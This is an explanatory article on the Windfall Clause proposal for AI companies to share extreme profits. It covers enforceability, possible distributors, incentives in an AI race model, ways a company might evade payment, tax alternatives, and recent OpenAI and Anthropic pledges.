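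The analogy with Zuckerberg's options at Facebook works for timing but less well for purpose. The options gave him a reason to make the company more valuable, and they paid out only if shareholders did well too. A donation to strangers wouldn't motivate anyone in that way, so directors would have to justify it by goodwill and lower political risk, which are harder to value. Their case is strongest when the expected cost is small, and a board that signed with a windfall in sight would need to show much larger benefits.

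A shareholder who waited to sue until the first huge payment fell due would probably be too late. Delaware courts generally allow three years for such claims, counted from the signing of the contract, and in Kahn v. Seaboard a court refused to treat each later payment as a new wrong. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent party to a contract, which would protect the distributor. This argument is based on the law as it stood in 2020, and no court has ruled on a promise of this size. O'Keefe and colleagues also looked at China, where company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", but they stressed that none of them was an expert on Chinese law.

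### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice of distributor open and set four criteria for it. The distributor should be effective, which on the broadest reading means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. It should be accountable, so that managers cannot divert money to themselves or their friends. It should be legitimate, which requires giving the people it serves some voice. It also has to be acceptable to companies, or they will not sign. These aims conflict, because the cheapest ways to save lives are mostly in the poorest countries, but voters elsewhere may resent a fund that gives them nothing. One remedy in the report is a guaranteed amount for every country.

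*The Windfall Clause* sketches three possible distributors. One, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants wherever the evidence showed the greatest benefit. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly helped their own country. The fund would also give outsiders a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money. This design would probably be the most effective of the three, but it would leave a small group of experts in charge of hundreds of billions of dollars.

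The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or every adult, an equal beneficiary. Trustees would invest the money or pay it out, and beneficiaries could sue them for neglecting their duties. Equal shares are easy to defend, but they would be small. Split among the roughly ten billion people likely to be alive in 2060, the $488 billion from the main example comes to about $49 each per year. This would help a family in extreme poverty, but it would not replace a lost salary in a rich country.

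A later project adopted the name but changed who would be paid first. In Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk, Anna Yelizarova presented a trust that would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise the income floor as money came in. People would not be treated equally at the start, but the payments would be large enough to matter. An organisation called Windfall Trust now works on policy, helping governments and societies prepare for the economic effects of AI, according to CSIS's podcast episode *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*.

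The third sketch, the AI for Good Fund, would spend the money on using AI to meet the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. Separate teams, or "pods", would cover areas such as health and infrastructure. An oversight body with seats for governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would start, fund and close the pods. Companies would probably like this design best, because it advertises their technology and gives them a role in running the fund. These features are also a reason for suspicion, since pods might buy AI services from the company that funds them. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed letting the company donate such services and deduct their value from what it owed, but only when a pod had asked for them.

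## Whether companies would sign and pay

The Windfall Clause works only if companies sign it voluntarily and later pay, even when they are rich enough to resist. Companies can promise most easily while payment looks remote, but the larger the sum they end up owing, the harder the promise will be to keep.

### Reasons to sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to win public goodwill, hire more easily and face less hostility from governments. Their most specific evidence, cited in *The Windfall Clause*, is a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some at Google and Microsoft had protested over how their employers used AI, so even a much smaller discount could be valuable. But the study concerns a company's whole reputation, and a promise to share profits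 that may never come is a small part of that.

The political argument is that governments would hesitate to seize or heavily tax a company whose success would benefit their citizens. This applies especially abroad, because a country that nationalised the company's local business would anger every other country expecting a share. AI companies increasingly need this protection. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described Anthropic as preparing for a record share sale while public reactions to AI grew more negative.

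These benefits could begin at signing, long before any large payment. But O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause to be a costly signal of good intentions and also cheap enough for directors to approve lawfully. People who understood how little a signatory expected to pay might not be very impressed.

Investors are another obstacle. If two companies have the same prospects and only one has promised away part of its windfall, the other offers a better return. Investors would then favor companies that had not signed, making one of those companies more likely to win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested addressing this by paying in shares. The distributor might hold bonds that convert into shares once profits reach the windfall level, while new investors bought preferred shares with a prior claim on those profits.

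A company that owes $100 billion under the clause can pay in cash or in new shares, but its existing shareholders lose $100 billion either way. It could protect new investors by exempting their shares from the clause, but that creates a loophole. If 80 original shares carry a 50% obligation and the company sells 10 exempt ones, the obligation falls to 44% of all profits. After years of fundraising, the original shares might be 1% of the total, and the company would owe only 0.5% of its profits. Investors can ignore the clause while a windfall seems very unlikely, but once they expect one, financial engineering will not reassure them.

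### A model of companies that gain by signing

Bova, Müller and Harack argued in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that rival companies might also want the clause for their own safety. They extended Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race, in which each company has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus $s$ wins. The winner's $s$ is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

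How much risk a company takes depends on its "enmity" towards its rivals, $e$. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the leader chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

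The clause makes losing less painful by having the winner give away a share $\tau$ of the prize. Companies may not like where the money goes, and "donation enmity", $e_{wc}$, measures this on the same scale, from 0 for a donation as good as keeping the money to 1 for one as bad as a disaster. The enmity that drives the race falls to

$$e' = e \, \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}.$$

In the example, if companies pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 and safety rises to 0.64. A pledge of about 71% of the prize would make the leader fully safe.

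Companies gain by joining if the extra safety is worth more to them than the money they give up. Bova and colleagues made the clause take effect only after every competitor had signed, so that no company would give anything up alone. In their main example, two companies with enmity of 0.5 decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead. Their formulas give an average disaster risk of 23% without the clause. If donation enmity is below about 0.42, both companies do better by pledging the whole prize, which removes the risk. With five companies, the risk without the clause is 45% and the limit rises to 0.67, so the companies would sign even if they liked the donations somewhat less than a rival's victory.

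Bova and colleagues concluded that companies would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead, but their own example makes this doubtful. A leader with a large enough lead will be fully safe even without the clause, so the clause only costs it money. With two companies and the same settings, the lead is that large 56% of the time.

The result also depends on very large pledges. The windfall function takes just under 10% of a $5 trillion profit, and a 10% pledge in the earlier example would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. The model supports a much stronger clause that all competitors sign together, but it gives a single company little reason to sign the published version alone.

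### When the promise stops being cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking", since companies would be less willing to sign as the expected cost rose. They used the same reasoning to answer the worry that signing would look like boasting about future wealth. Directors have to protect shareholders, so their willingness to sign suggests that they do not expect a windfall soon. But this means that the companies most willing to sign are also the least likely to have to pay.

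By late 2026 the leading AI companies could no longer treat the chance of a windfall as negligible. Anthropic went public in November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A company at the windfall threshold would earn about $1.17 trillion a year before tax. If investors valued it at 20 times its profits after a 21% tax, it would be worth about $18 trillion. As a rough estimate, if Anthropic would be worthless without a windfall, its valuation would imply about an 8% chance of an immediate windfall, or a 21% chance of one in ten years at a discount rate of 10% a year.

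Investors probably also value Anthropic's ordinary business, in which case both figures are too high. The market's estimate could still be close to the 1% that O'Keefe and colleagues used to calculate the clause's cost. But the legal case for signing depends on such a low number, and a board would now need to argue for it.

### Whether a signatory would pay

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. The contract's drafters would have to anticipate that effort, on a budget set when the windfall was only a possibility. Even if they had $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much.

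Leike looked for precedents and found nothing close. In the McLibel case, McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet and reportedly spent several million pounds. The activists mostly represented themselves and spent about £30,000, so McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one. They lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair.

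The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original ceiling of $1 trillion. Under the brackets in *The Windfall Clause*, with gross world product at its 2025 level, the company would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. The ratio would still be 200,000 to one. A better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns, since a thousand extra lawyers add little to the best arguments. But the company could also spend money outside court, for example by lobbying for a law to cancel the debt. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves listed bribes and threats to judges and lawmakers among the dangers. Leike's critique helped inspire O'Keefe's later work on AI systems designed to obey the law, which would refuse to help their owners bribe or threaten officials.

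Careful drafting can close the more obvious loopholes. Because the clause covers subsidiaries, a company cannot reduce what it owes by moving money between them. It also cannot lawfully pay dividends out of money it already owes.

Selling the technology is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the sale price would count as profit, so the company would owe a share of that instead. This works if the technology already earns a windfall and the price reflects it, but a company could avoid most of the cost by selling earlier. Suppose a company with no other profits sold promising but unproven technology for $1 trillion. The price would be below the windfall threshold, and the company would owe less than $9 billion. A buyer that had never signed the clause would owe nothing on its later profits from the technology.

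John Bridge, then a law student, examined such breaches under English law and doubted that courts had an adequate remedy. Courts usually award damages, which are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Before a windfall, the distributor would have to prove how likely one was, and a sceptical judge might dismiss the prospect as "remote speculation" and award almost nothing. A court can instead order a company to carry out the contract. But judges tend not to do this when money seems an adequate substitute, and they will not force a company to break a later contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A company close to a windfall might therefore do better to break its promise and risk a lawsuit, which lawyers call efficient breach.

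Bridge's objection is weaker once the profits exist, because anyone can then calculate the amount due. For earlier breaches, he suggested that a panel of experts estimate the lost windfall, though the company would push for sceptics on the panel. He also raised the possibility of regular disclosure, without which the distributor might never find the evidence it needed. Finally, he suggested paying in shares. English courts treat some shares as unique, so they are more likely to order a company to issue them than to pay money.

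O'Keefe and colleagues had also suggested giving the distributor part of the company. Their other protections included making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, choosing courts with reliable enforcement, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. Shares help more with the problem of payment than with the problem of investors. A distributor that already owns shares does not have to extract a new payment every year, and the company cannot pay an ordinary dividend on that class of shares without paying the distributor too.

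### Taxing the profits instead

Governments could simply tax the windfall. An elected legislature has a stronger claim than a private contract to decide who should get the money, and tax authorities have more power to collect it. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted this and said they would welcome a well-designed tax.

They argue for the clause on practical grounds. It needs the agreement of only a few companies, not a political majority, and companies may prefer making a donation, which earns them credit, to paying a tax. A government that waits for the windfall before passing a tax will have to overcome lobbying by an extremely rich company. Another advantage is that money from the clause can go to people abroad. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise presents the clause as a middle way, given concern that taxes may be insufficient.

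The international argument is the most convincing, because most people live in countries with no leading AI company to tax. The political argument partly weakens itself, because companies are supposed to sign in order to reduce the pressure for taxes. A country could therefore lose reliable revenue in exchange for a promise that is harder to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed an independent body that could let a fair global tax replace the clause but refuse to let a badly designed national tax replace it.

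The clause, like a tax on profits, can discourage investment. A project that returns 20% before tax returns about 12% after a 21% tax and a 20% donation, if the company cannot deduct the donation. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that windfalls are too unlikely to affect present decisions much. This argument is weaker for a company that already earns windfall profits, although they added that sharing its gains might then matter more than further innovation.

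### What companies and politicians have proposed

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it. Companies have made other promises, mostly involving shares.

OpenAI adopted the closest equivalent to the Windfall Clause in 2019, when it capped investors' returns. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The company abandoned the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their price rose more than tenfold. This gives the foundation a large stake even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but investors would keep much more of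 an extreme fortune than they would have under the cap. The change also shows that a binding limit offers little protection if the people it binds can renegotiate it before it takes effect.

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced its own plan to commit 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the November valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Because these additions depend on the company's value, the fund could grow long before profits reached the windfall threshold. But the additions are optional. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, so the plan lacks the independent distributor that could take a signatory to court.

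Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explained in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the fund's legal form also exempts it from the rule that foundations distribute at least 5% of their endowment. It can pay individuals directly but has to disclose less than a foundation. Anthropic has mentioned payments to "specific populations" without naming any. Separately, its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their own shares, which Pollard valued at $112 billion.

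In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader arrangement, a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. The policy proposal does not commit OpenAI to anything. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time 50% stock tax would be compulsory if Congress passed it, and the tax would not depend on a windfall.

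| Arrangement | Is it binding? | What triggers it | Who receives the money | Does it reach people abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Yes, once a company signs | Profits above 0.1% of gross world product, with large payments above 1% | An independent distributor | Yes, by design |
| OpenAI's profit cap | It was until the restructuring | An investor's return reaching the cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | At the nonprofit's discretion |
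| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Yes, the foundation owns the shares | Dividends or share sales | Causes the foundation chooses | At the foundation's discretion |
| Anthropic's fund | Subject to stockholder approval, with optional additions | Approval, then growth in the company's value | A fund Anthropic owns, with beneficiaries undecided | Possibly |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No | Adoption of the policy | Members of the public | No commitment |
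| Sanders's bill | Only if it becomes law | Enactment | The US government | Only if the government chooses |
| Windfall Trust | No, it is a plan for a recipient | Donations | The poorest people first | Yes, by design |

The Windfall Trust needs someone to fund its plan for paying people across borders. Anthropic has identified a large source of money for its fund but has not decided who should get it. A contract between the two would come much closer to the original proposal than either does alone.
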